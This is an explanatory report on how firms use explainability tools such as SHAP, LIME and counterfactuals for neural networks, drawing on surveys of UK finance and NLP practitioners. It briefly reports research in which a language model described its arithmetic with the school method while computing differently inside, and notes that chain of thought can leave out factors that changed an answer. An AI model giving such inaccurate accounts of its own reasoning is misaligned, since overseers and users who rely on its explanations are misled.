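# Commercial use of explainability tools for large neural networks

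## What it means to explain a large neural network

An explainability tool is software or a method that explains to people why an AI model gave an output or how the model works. Companies use these tools mainly to debug their models, comply with the law and give customers reasons to trust a decision. The tools are needed because most of today's strongest models are neural networks, and nobody writes down the rules that a neural network follows. A bank that scores loan applications with a short formula can point to where income enters the calculation. If the bank uses a neural network, it may get better predictions, but it can point only to a very long list of numbers.

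### Parameters, activations and tokens

A neural network passes data through layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function $f$ to the sum:

$$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The $x$'s are the incoming numbers, the $w$'s are the weights and $b$ is an offset. The result, $a$, is the neuron's activation, which feeds the next layer. The weights and offsets together are the network's parameters. An algorithm, rather than a developer, sets their values during training. It adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes on examples (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). After training, the parameters normally stay fixed, while the activations change with each input.

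Model size means the number of parameters, and it varies enormously. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper for financial regulators, discusses deep networks with thousands of parameters alongside GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model with 175 billion.

A language model is a network that developers have trained to continue text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one of the likely tokens at random, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The same question can therefore get different answers. A 300-token answer takes about 300 runs of the network, so there is no single computation to explain, unlike a credit score, which a model computes from an application in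 one run.

### The families of explanation

Feature attribution gives each input feature, such as an applicant's income or one word of a text, a score for its contribution to the output. SHAP and LIME, the best-known methods, estimate these scores from how the output changes when the input changes. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give an example from insurance supervisors in which a customer learns that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, the type of vehicle 30% and location 20%.

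A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, an applicant might be told that they would have been approved if their income had been higher.

Other tools analyze the network's internal activity, or activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect some property from the activations, such as whether a text is in French. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents the activations using a few active items from a large dictionary. Each item is a learned feature, which is distinct from an input feature, although the literature often calls both "features".

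Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes before its answer. Each token the model writes becomes input for the tokens that follow, so this text can influence the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. But it can leave out factors that changed the answer, as it did in experiments collected in *State over Tokens* (2025).

Data attribution estimates which training examples made the model more likely to produce a given output. An engineer who finds mislabelled examples this way can remove them and retrain the model.

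The last family avoids the problem by building a model that people can read directly. In a decision tree, a reader follows a chain of if-then rules from the application to the verdict. A generalised additive model adds up a separate curve for each input feature, so anyone can plot how income affects the score. In the position paper *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) prefer such models where feasible, but point out that no such design is known for large language models. Even these models become unreadable once they are large enough. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite an estimate that people can take in only about seven rules at once, and a tree with 10,000 branches is in practice a black box.

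### Counterfactual explanations

The standard example comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. An applicant with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan, and learns that an income of £45,000 would have brought an offer. In the general form, the model returned a certain score because some variables had certain values; if those variables had had other values, and all the rest had stayed the same, the score would have been different. The ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible. For a model $f$, an actual input $x$ and a desired output $y'$, a search looks for the input $x'$ that solves

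$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y'$$

where $d$ measures the distance between two inputs.

The distance measure $d$ determines which counterfactual is nearest. For example, it determines whether £5,000 of extra income is a bigger change than one fewer credit card. Wachter and colleagues do not settle on a measure. They suggest that several different counterfactuals will often help a person more than the nearest one.

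A company can search for a counterfactual by trying out inputs and looking at the outputs, without understanding the model's parameters or disclosing them. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, adds that counterfactuals are always true of the model because they rest on its actual predictions, whereas some other methods only approximate the boundary between approval and refusal. That is right, but the £45,000 figure holds only for the present model and for an application in which nothing else has changed. A person whose pay rises by half has often just changed jobs, which may itself count against them, and the bank may have replaced the model by the time they reapply.

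So a good counterfactual has to do more than flip the output. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a review of the field, lists what else researchers want from one:

- The change should be small. If $10,000 of extra income is enough, there is no point in recommending $50,000.
- It should involve few input features, although altering fewer of them can mean altering each one more.
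- It should leave alone what nobody can change. Advice to become ten years younger is no advice.
- It should be realistic, meaning close to the training data and consistent with the way features go together in life.

A counterfactual that breaks the third rule can still be useful to someone other than the applicant, such as a compliance officer. If changing a legally protected attribute flips the decision, that is a sign of bias in the model, according to the review.

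Counterfactual explanations work better for a form with twenty fields than for a page of prose. For an image or a long text, the nearest input that changes the output may differ from the original only by faint noise or an odd spelling, in which case the counterfactual is accurate but doesn't help a customer.

### Who asks for an explanation

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) sorts the people who need explanations into developers, operators, validators and subjects. In a bank, the developers are engineers, the operators are loan officers, the validators are risk and compliance staff, and the subjects are customers. Supervisors, the officials who oversee banks and insurers, do work similar to that of validators, but from outside the firm.

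Suppose the bank's model refuses a loan. The engineer wants to know whether the model relied on something it should have ignored, such as a default value in a field the applicant left blank. If it did, the engineer will repair the data or retrain the model. The engineer will accept an explanation that takes training to read. Compliance staff care more about the pattern across thousands of refusals, which they check for unlawful discrimination and for behaviour that contradicts the model's documentation. A supervisor wants to judge whether the outputs are appropriate and whether to hold the bank to account, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues doubt that a supervisor will trust results that nobody can understand. The loan officer has to decide, probably within minutes, whether to follow the model or overrule it.

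Wachter and colleagues propose that explanations should help customers understand the decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to succeed next time. A single explanation may not do all three. The £45,000 counterfactual gives the customer a target, but it is little help to someone who suspects the bank has the wrong address on file.

Engineers, validators and supervisors mostly need global explanations, which describe a model's overall behaviour, while customers and loan officers need local ones, which concern a single output. A tool that a company bought for one group may not help another.

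### Faithful, comprehensible, useful

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model actually computed. Comprehensibility is how well a person can understand the explanation and use it, for example to predict what the model will do with the next application. Usefulness is whether it helps that person with the task at hand. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) draws a similar distinction but replaces comprehensibility with plausibility, which is whether an explanation appears understandable and convincing to people. Plausibility is easier to achieve than comprehensibility, because a reader can find an explanation convincing and still be unable to predict anything from it.

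An explanation of a neural network can be easy to understand and still be wrong. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), by the AI developer Anthropic, examines the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model of undisclosed size, as it added 36 and 59. The paper reports that the network ran two computations in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the answer and the other finding its exact last digit, and combined them to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the 1. That description has little to do with what happened inside the network, probably because the model learned to explain arithmetic from human explanations and learned to do arithmetic separately.

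An accurate but unreadable explanation is easy to produce, because the network itself is one. Its parameters, together with the input, the activations and the program that runs the model, account for every output completely. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese language model whose parameters anyone can download, has 1.6 trillion parameters, and a person reading one per second would need about 50,000 years to get through them. Practical tools have to give up some accuracy to become readable, and even then they can be hard to read. The type of diagram that Anthropic used for the sum captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and researchers needed a few hours to understand one, even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

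A readable but unfaithful explanation is more dangerous than an unreadable one, because nothing warns the reader that it is wrong. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. If that explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the result may be the worst possible. A judge given an unreadable printout would at least know that they hadn't learned how the model reached its prediction.

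An explanation can be faithful without being useful. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe a tool that correctly highlights a lesion on a mammogram. If the radiologist had already found the lesion, the highlight adds no information about the diagnosis or what to do next.

Researchers test indirectly whether an explanation is faithful, because nobody has a record of the model's "true reasons" to check it against. For feature attribution on text, Sun describes two common tests. One deletes the words with the highest scores to see whether the model's confidence falls, and the other keeps only those words to see whether the prediction stays the same. For explanations in prose, researchers insert a word that changes the prediction and check whether the explanation mentions it. Each test has weaknesses. For example, deleting words can leave a text unlike anything in the model's training data, and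 the model's output on such a text may reveal little about its normal behaviour. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that a method can pass some tests of faithfulness and fail others.

Usefulness gets much less attention than faithfulness. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It found that 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11% included a study with users. The researchers agreed with the model on 88% of a sample of 25 answers. Buyers will therefore find many faithfulness scores but little evidence that a tool helps people do a job.

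### Why larger does not mean more capable

It is hard to tell whether explanations get worse as models grow by comparing an old model with a new one, because a new release usually differs in capability, training and design as well as size.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro differs from its predecessor, V3.2, in several ways at once. It is larger, and in the V4 technical report, DeepSeek (2026) describes a new attention mechanism (the part of the network that relates tokens to one another), new connections between layers, a different training algorithm, and a final stage in which the developers trained separate specialist models and merged their skills into one model. If V4-Pro's explanations turned out harder to follow than V3.2's, comparing the two models would not show which change was responsible.

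The size of a mixture-of-experts model such as V4-Pro is ambiguous. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, but only 49 billion are active at a time because it sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks.

A newer model can also be smaller and more capable than an older one. DeepSeek's V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and its base version beat the base version of the larger V3.2 on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's internal tests. Across the industry, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from later stages of training and from extra computation when models are used, rather than from size alone.

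Larger models do seem to know more. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked language models 1,400 factual questions of graded obscurity and compared the scores of 93 open models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, with their sizes. Size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. Newer models did not recall detectably more facts than older ones of the same size. On reasoning tests, however, one estimate that Li cites has a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matching a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023. V4-Flash and V4-Pro are consistent with these findings. They share a design and trained on similar amounts of text, and the smaller model is weaker on knowledge but comes close on reasoning when it has more tokens to reason with.

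Comparing models of different sizes from the same family gives better evidence about how size affects explanations than comparing successive releases, because the design and training stay nearly constant. It still does not isolate the effect of size, since the larger model is normally also more capable. To separate size from capability, a researcher would also have to compare models of different sizes that perform equally well.

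For many commercial models, even the first step is impossible because the leading closed developers do not disclose parameter counts. Li estimates these counts from factual recall, but the true figure could plausibly be three times higher or lower. Claims that explanations of the newest closed model are worse "because it is larger" are therefore usually made without a published parameter count to support them.

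## Which explanation methods firms use, and for what purposes

Surveys and interviews published between 2020 and 2026 consistently show that practitioners use feature attribution more than any other kind of explanation. Their findings about what people use it for are less consistent. They provide little direct evidence about large neural networks, because many of the models participants described were smaller or of a different type, and some researchers didn't ask about the model.

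### Methods and models in UK finance

The largest of these studies is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The 118 firms that responded included 50 UK banks, 19 insurers and 18 international banks. Three quarters of the firms used AI, up from 58% in the 2022 survey. Of those using AI, 81%, or about 70 firms, applied some explainability method.

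The most popular methods were feature importance (72%) and SHAP (64%). The Bank uses "feature importance" to mean a general ranking of a model's inputs by how much they matter, whereas SHAP can also score the inputs to a single decision. More than half of the firms used three or more methods, which is unsurprising if the same model has to satisfy both validators and loan officers.

These are percentages of firms, so they don't show how many models firms explained. The median firm had nine AI use cases, while the median among large international banks was 49. A bank with 49 use cases counts the same whether it runs SHAP only on its credit model or explains every model.

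Large neural networks were a minority of the AI in these firms. Gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, made up 32% of use cases. Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, came second with 10%, followed closely by random forests (another way of combining trees) and single decision trees. Firms also reported linear models and older kinds of neural network. SHAP suits much of this work because a typical credit or insurance model takes a limited number of named inputs.

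Foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data so that they can be adapted to many tasks, made up 17% of use cases. That is hard to reconcile with the 10% for transformers, because nearly all foundation models are transformers. Firms could also describe a model simply as third-party or proprietary, and some probably did so because they didn't know what type of model a vendor's product used.

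Foundation models were most common in legal departments (29% of models) and human resources (28%). Firms rated 71% of foundation-model uses as low in materiality, meaning importance to the business and its customers, compared with 62% of all AI uses. They rated only 12% of foundation-model uses as high. These figures imply that foundation models accounted for only about one in eight high-materiality uses, where the pressure to explain a decision is presumably greatest.

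Many firms that used explainability methods did not claim to understand their AI completely. Of the firms using AI or planning to, 46% reported only a partial understanding of the technologies they used and 34% a complete one. Even if all of the 34% used an explainability method, they would make up only about half of the firms that did. The Bank of England attributes the incomplete understanding largely to models from outside suppliers, which made up a third of all use cases.

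The next edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), is the fourth in the series. The law firm Burges Salmon (2026) described the survey as voluntary and open until 31 July 2026. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), relays some of the results from a report in the *Financial Times*. About 100 firms completed the full questionnaire and reported their own figures. Of these firms, 80% had deployed AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence, but only 2% gave those agents much autonomy.

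Third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that the firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms reported a deep understanding of these outside systems, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances. The 24% isn't comparable with the 34% that claimed complete understanding in 2024, because the earlier question also covered models that firms had built themselves. Using a supplier's model can limit a bank's choice of explanation tools. The bank can run SHAP or search for counterfactuals if the supplier lets it submit enough inputs, but it can't train a probe or a sparse autoencoder without access to the model's activations.

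### Text classifiers and research projects

Outside finance the samples are much smaller. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues contacted 94 experts and interviewed 15 people who work with models that process language. The interviews took place by video between December 2023 and September 2024. The interviewees came from nine countries, and most were data scientists, engineers or university researchers. The paper lists ten participants from industry but counts nine in its limitations section, possibly because a data scientist at a start-up's research lab could go in either group.

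Eight of the 15 had used SHAP and seven had used LIME. Everyone had used at least one, so if the counts are complete, nobody named both. Six had used gradient-based methods, which calculate how sensitive the output is to each input. Three named something else, such as a decision tree that sorts texts into categories. They mostly used these alongside SHAP or LIME, to get a different type of explanation or compare results.

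The interviewees applied these methods to models that detect hate speech, depression or misinformation, and to one that matches CVs to jobs. A data scientist at a delivery platform had found them helpful in insurance and finance projects for understanding why a model accepted or rejected a claim. Most of these are classification tasks, in which a model picks a label from a short list, so there is only one output to explain. Dhaini and colleagues suggest that SHAP and LIME were so common partly because classification was. They don't report the sizes of the models.

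Moshkovitz and colleagues, in addition to their review of research papers, surveyed 43 people about a recent project. Nine had used only models that people can read directly, and the main results leave them out. Of the remaining 34, 24 worked in academia and six in industry. They could choose more than one kind of method:

| Kind of method | Share of the 34 respondents |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 70.6% |
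| Concept-based explanations, such as sparse autoencoders | 29.4% |
| Counterfactual explanations | 26.5% |
| Models that people can read directly | 26.5% |
| Explanations based on a language model | 23.5% |
| Mechanistic interpretability (analysis of a network's internal computations) | 11.8% |
| Data attribution | 8.8% |

Feature attribution is well ahead, but "feature attribution" covers a lot. The 24 people who used it named 16 different techniques between them.

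The research literature focuses more on concept-based explanations, which were the main subject of 31% of the conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues reviewed, compared with 18% for feature attribution. Practice may lag behind research, in which case the tools in use will change over the next few years. Or the newer methods may not yet do what practitioners need. The survey doesn't show which of these is true, though attribution's lead was surprisingly large given that most respondents were academics.

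### What people use the explanations for

The earliest of the studies, *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020), found that explanations were used mostly by machine-learning engineers, to check and debug models before release. It reports interviews with about fifty people at about thirty organisations. Roughly thirty of the interviewees discussed how their organisations had deployed explanations of individual predictions. Feature importance was the most common method and Shapley values the most common form of it, much as in the later studies.

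The paper lists eight deployed uses. Engineers read the explanations in five of them, and specialist staff (loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators) read them in the other three. None of the eight was for the people affected by the decisions. The only counterfactual tool on the list was for a model dealing with access to Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. It too was for engineers, although researchers usually present counterfactuals as something to give the applicant.

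The interviewees had several reasons for keeping explanations inside the organisation. Explanations often conflicted with what experts believed, sometimes because the model had picked up a coincidental pattern in its data. Some organisations therefore had an expert check each explanation before a user saw it. Some kinds of explanation took too long to compute while a user waited, and realistic counterfactuals were hard to find. Some explanations also risked revealing private information.

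Bhatt and colleagues also report interviews with about twenty data scientists whose teams did not yet use explainability tools. They wanted help with debugging first of all. One wondered whether a model with 60 input features would do as well with five. They also wanted warnings when incoming data drifted from the training data in ways that affected the model's output, and explanations they could give customers, including those who complained. In financial organisations, every deployed model had to pass an internal audit, and the data scientists hoped explanations would help show that a model was sound.

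The person who asks for an explainability tool may have a different purpose from the person who uses it. Some executives considered explanations necessary to meet their organisation's published AI principles. One research scientist described explainability as "strongly advised and marketed by higher-ups", and in some organisations it became a formality. A company could therefore cite transparency as its reason for adopting a tool but use the tool only for debugging.

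In the interviews by Dhaini and colleagues, the most common motive was to justify a model's outputs to someone else, which the paper classifies as at least part of the motive for 13 of the 15 interviewees. Many mentioned trust. A data scientist at a small AI consultancy said that clients such as doctors and patients were afraid to rely on a model that gave no reasons, and that explanations could "remove the blockage". This kind of trust is almost a requirement for making a sale. Debugging was also a common motive, for example in machine translation and legal work, and one researcher wanted explanations to help write content moderation rules.

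In Dhaini and colleagues' table of motives, only one interviewee's entry mentions compliance with regulations. The table doesn't support as broad a conclusion as theirs, that practitioners and researchers both see explainability as essential for meeting regulatory requirements. Their "justify" category is defined to include both trust and compliance, so a high count for it doesn't show that compliance was a frequent concern.

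When Moshkovitz and colleagues asked about goals, 58.8% of respondents chose understanding patterns in data, the same share chose enhancing trust, and 52.9% chose debugging and improving models. Only three people (8.8%) chose compliance with regulations.

### Why the studies rank purposes differently

Much of the disagreement comes from who answered. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed mostly academics, and a medical researcher who trains a model on patient records may be more interested in what it reveals about the disease than in the model itself. That would explain why understanding data ranks higher than one would expect in a lending department. Academics also rarely have to defend a model to a financial supervisor. Only six respondents came from industry, so the 8.8% for compliance gives almost no information about companies.

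Dhaini and colleagues spoke to many people who build models for clients and so naturally think about what a client will accept. Most of the organisations in the 2020 study were members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works on good practice in AI, and only about half the organisations studied were businesses.

The questions also differed. Respondents choosing from a list of goals can easily select trust, and more than half did. Bhatt and colleagues asked who actually received the explanations, which is harder to answer by stating a hope. Their finding that engineers were the main readers is compatible with the later finding that people hope to build trust, even within the same company.

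Sector and type of model also matter. Dhaini and colleagues interviewed 15 people, four of whom gave examples from finance, medicine or matching CVs to jobs in which explanations were a main requirement of the project. Of all 15, seven called explainability a main requirement, five called it an extra feature, and three had not considered it as either. An error in a credit model has different consequences from an error in a misinformation filter, and different people will demand an explanation.

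The Bank of England's 2024 results for finance list explanation methods but not their purposes. More than half of the firms tested how complex their models were, and the tests designed for AI often considered interpretability as well as the number of parameters. This suggests that some firms consider how explainable a model is when they assess it, as well as after it makes a decision. Burges Salmon notes that lack of explainability was among the top-ranked risks in a global survey of AI in financial services. None of these studies sampled banks' risk and legal teams separately, but the figure for compliance would very likely be much higher than 8.8% in a survey of those teams.

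Of the three commercial purposes, debugging has the strongest evidence. It appears in every study that asked about purposes, and it was what people were actually using the tools for in 2020. Trust is at least as common as a stated aim, but that doesn't show that customers saw an explanation or that it changed their minds.

### How practitioners choose a method and check it

Respondents to a survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues cited convenience and popularity more often than scientific support as reasons for choosing an explanation method. More than half (52.9%) chose their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 47.1% because it was popular. Only 29.4% cited rigorous research and testing, and 23.5% wanted an interface that was easy for the end user.

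SHAP and LIME are popular partly because both have free, well-known software packages that let an engineer produce scores in an afternoon. Widely used methods also attract more users because they have more tutorials and are easier to justify to colleagues. SHAP may still be a good choice, but its 64% share among UK financial firms is weak evidence that it explains models better than the alternatives.

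The nine respondents who used only directly readable models gave different reasons, and six of them said that rigorous research backed their choice. The group is tiny, but its members had made a more deliberate decision, because they had to consider explanation when choosing the model instead of adding it afterwards.

Once the 34 others had an explanation, they checked it in various ways:

- 44.1% compared it with expert knowledge.
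- 38.2% ran sanity checks suited to the problem.
- 35.3% used a quantitative metric.
- 11.8% carried out a user study.
- 23.5% did not check whether it was correct. Most of this group assumed that it was, because it matched their expectations.

Comparing an explanation with expert knowledge is the most popular check but a poor test of faithfulness. Suppose a credit model relies on the default value in a blank field. A credit expert would find a faithful explanation of this model absurd, but would accept an unfaithful one that highlighted income and existing debts. The comparison works well for finding a model that has learned something odd, but only if the explanation is already known to be faithful. The organisations in the 2020 study also generally treated expert judgement as the standard that explanations should meet, according to Bhatt and colleagues.

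In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, the two most common difficulties were not knowing how to check an explanation's quality and understanding the results or explaining them to end users, each reported by 44.1% of respondents. The survey also found that 26.5% did not know how to set the method's parameters (the options a user must choose before running it), and 23.5% did not know which method to pick.

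### Satisfaction and obstacles

The two studies that covered satisfaction seem to contradict each other. Dhaini and colleagues interviewed 15 people, 11 of whom said their methods were not sufficient for their goals. Of the 34 people Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 44.1% said the method had helped significantly, 32.4% said it had helped moderately, and one person said it hadn't helped at all.

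Both results can be right, because a tool can help and still not be enough. An engineer may be glad to learn which words pushed a text classifier towards "hate speech" and still be unable to tell a client why the model treats two similar posts differently. The samples also differ, since the interviews dealt only with language, where a word rarely means much out of context, while the survey covered any kind of project. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who liked their explanations may have been more willing to take part, and they cite earlier research in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

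All nine people who used only readable models said the models had helped, and seven said they had helped significantly. These users could read the model directly, so they did not need to check whether a separate explanation matched it. They may also have had easier problems, since people tend to use simple models when those are good enough.

The interviewees described ten obstacles to wider use, several of which concern computing resources. SHAP and LIME have to run a model many times, which takes computing power and memory. On a large model, the delay can make explanations useless in a live product. Some software packages were no longer maintained. The existing tools cover a fixed set of classification tasks, and interviewees wanted them extended to generated text.

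Practitioners also faced difficulties unrelated to computing costs. They lacked agreed definitions and benchmarks, so they had no good way to choose between two methods that explained the same output differently. Explanations that made sense to engineers often meant little to clients. Engineers could also lack the knowledge they needed; one example was an engineer trying to interpret a model's decisions about medical texts without any medical training. Explanations were harder to obtain for languages other than English, which have less good data. Industry interviewees were unsure what new laws such as the EU's AI Act required of them. Models that people can read directly often performed worse, which was tolerable in low-stakes work but a problem in medicine and law, where clients want both accuracy and reasons.

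### The gap around large neural networks

None of these studies measures how companies explain large neural networks. Bhatt and colleagues published in January 2020, before GPT-3 appeared. Some of the uses they describe, such as detecting smiles in photographs, probably involved neural networks, but not ones on the scale of today's language models. In the UK survey, a firm could report using both SHAP and a foundation model without having applied SHAP to that model. The published questions from Moshkovitz and colleagues cover methods, goals, audiences and checks, but not the type or size of the model. Eight of their respondents used explanations based on a language model and four used mechanistic interpretability, too few to support any estimate for industry.

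The most direct evidence comes from the interviews with language specialists, who mostly described what they could not do. They reported that their usual methods became infeasible on large language models because of the models' size and complexity. Dhaini and colleagues conclude that a smaller model, which the familiar tools can handle, will often be enough for the task. They expect practitioners to use SHAP and LIME less and methods built for large language models more, and they left the question of how practitioners work with these models for later research.

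Their last interview took place in September 2024, and the UK figures on methods came out two months later. By 2026, four in five of the UK firms that answered the regulators had deployed AI agents, which usually run on large language models. The figures for SHAP and feature importance therefore describe a mix of models that has since changed, and the 81% figure is not evidence that a similar share of firms can explain what their agents do. The Bank of England already asks firms which types of model and which explanation methods they use. Asking which methods they apply to which models would show how many firms use explanation methods on the models behind their agents.

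## How feature attribution works, and how it fares on large models

Feature attribution divides the credit or blame for a model's output among its inputs. SHAP, which 64% of firms in the Bank of England's 2024 survey reported using, does this with a formula from game theory. Researchers devised SHAP and the other common methods before today's large language models existed, mostly for models that give one output from a manageable number of inputs.

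### Shapley values

Suppose several people earn money together and want to divide it. The Shapley value gives each person the average amount they add when the group assembles one person at a time, in random order. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on this idea, with inputs in place of people and the model's output in place of money. The share of input $i$ is

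$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $F$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is a subset that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the score to expect from the model when only the inputs in $S$ are known. The square bracket is what $i$ adds to $S$. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

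Take a credit model with three inputs. An applicant scores 35, and the average applicant scores 50.

| Inputs known | Expected score |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| Income | 60 |
| Debt | 45 |
| Late payments | 30 |
| Income and debt | 55 |
| Income and late payments | 45 |
| Debt and late payments | 20 |
| All three | 35 |

Three inputs can arrive in six orders. Each row below shows how far the score moves as each input becomes known.

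| Order | Income | Debt | Late payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, late payments | +10 | −5 | −20 |
| Income, late payments, debt | +10 | −10 | −15 |
| Debt, income, late payments | +10 | −5 | −20 |
| Debt, late payments, income | +15 | −5 | −25 |
| Late payments, income, debt | +15 | −10 | −20 |
| Late payments, debt, income | +15 | −10 | −20 |
| **Average** | **+12.5** | **−7.5** | **−20** |

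The averages are the Shapley values. They sum to −15, which is exactly the gap between the average score and this applicant's score.

Averaging hides some of what the model does. Income adds 10 points when late payments are unknown and 15 when they are known, and 12.5 is only the average of the two. The −20 for late payments compares this applicant with the average one, across situations in which some of the other facts are missing, but it is easy to misread as the number of points a clean record would add. A customer who wants to know how a clean record would change the score needs a counterfactual.

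Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only additive shares that meet three conditions. The shares must sum to the output, a missing input must get nothing, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination. This result is a good reason to prefer SHAP to an arbitrary formula, but it takes $v(S)$ as given. Most models can't accept a blank field, so the software fills in the "unknown" inputs with values from other applicants and averages the resulting scores, which is the source of many of SHAP's problems.

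### LIME, integrated gradients and permutation importance

LIME takes a different route. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed approximating a complicated model with a simple one that only has to be right near a single input. For a text classifier, it works like this:

1. Treat each word as a switch that is on (present) or off (deleted).
2. Create many variants of the text by switching off random words, and run the model on each.
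3. Give more weight to the variants that are closest to the original.
4. Fit a linear formula with a small number of words to the results. Its coefficients are the scores.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{z} e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2$$

where $f$ is the original model, $x$ is the original text, $z$ runs over the variants and $D$ measures distance. The user has to choose $\sigma$, which determines how near is near enough. Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 variants, but about ten minutes for one by Inception, an image network from Google.

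LIME's coefficients may not add up to the model's output. Lundberg and Lee found a way to weight the variants so that the same kind of regression produces Shapley values. Their version, Kernel SHAP, works on any model that a firm can run repeatedly.

Integrated gradients require access to the network itself. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when an input changes very slightly. On its own it can mislead, because a network's response may have levelled off. If a model stops rewarding income above £80,000, the gradient for someone who earns £100,000 is zero, even though income helped them a great deal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore add up gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, such as a black image, to the actual input $x$:

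$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Software approximates the integral by calculating gradients at points along the line, and Sundararajan and colleagues usually found 20 to 300 points sufficient. With enough points, the scores sum to approximately the difference between the outputs at $x$ and $x'$, so an engineer can check whether more are needed.

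Permutation importance describes a model's overall behaviour instead of a single decision. An engineer measures the model's accuracy on a set of applications, then shuffles the income column so that each applicant has someone else's income, and measures accuracy again. The loss in accuracy is the importance of income. The engineer then restores the column and repeats the process for debt, late payments and the other inputs.

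### Correlated inputs

Shuffling one column at a time creates people who could not exist. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) cites children who are retired and people who finished high school before they were born. The training data contained nobody like that, so the model's output for them is close to arbitrary, yet it counts towards the importance score. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) attributes the problem to correlated inputs combined with a flexible model, as when a firm uses a neural network on customer data.

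The usual way of calculating SHAP has the same weakness. To estimate $v(S)$, the software normally fills in unknown inputs as if they were independent of the known ones, so it may pair the applicant's small loan with someone else's large monthly repayment.

Cickovic and Serafino (2026), two members of the Bank of England's staff, measured how much this matters in *Explainability in machine learning*, a staff blog post that gives their own views. They generated artificial data with 50,000 rows and 50 inputs. The quantity to predict was a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise, so they knew each input's true importance. The inputs were independent in one version of the data and correlated in the other. The correlations were mostly weak, with a median absolute value of about 0.20, which they consider typical of credit data.

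They trained a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosting model and a neural network on each version. They then ranked the inputs with SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes as one input varies. They compared each ranking of the top ten inputs with the true one, using a coefficient that is 1 when the orders match and negative when they tend to be reversed. They repeated the procedure 500 times.

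With independent inputs, every method scored close to 1. With correlated inputs, the median score typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs scored below zero. In many runs, one of the three most important inputs dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten, while inputs that hardly mattered moved up. A bank has only one dataset, so it would not know whether its own ranking was accurate.

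The test compared explanations with the rule that generated the data, so it mixes the model's errors with the explanation's errors. A random forest can learn the wrong weights when inputs overlap, and a faithful explanation of that forest would then also disagree with the true rule. The combined error matters to a bank that wants to know what makes borrowers default, but a validator who wants to know what the model is doing would need to separate the two. The test also used models of tabular data with 50 inputs, which are very different from language models. However, treating inputs as independent is even less realistic for language, because words in a sentence depend so heavily on one another.

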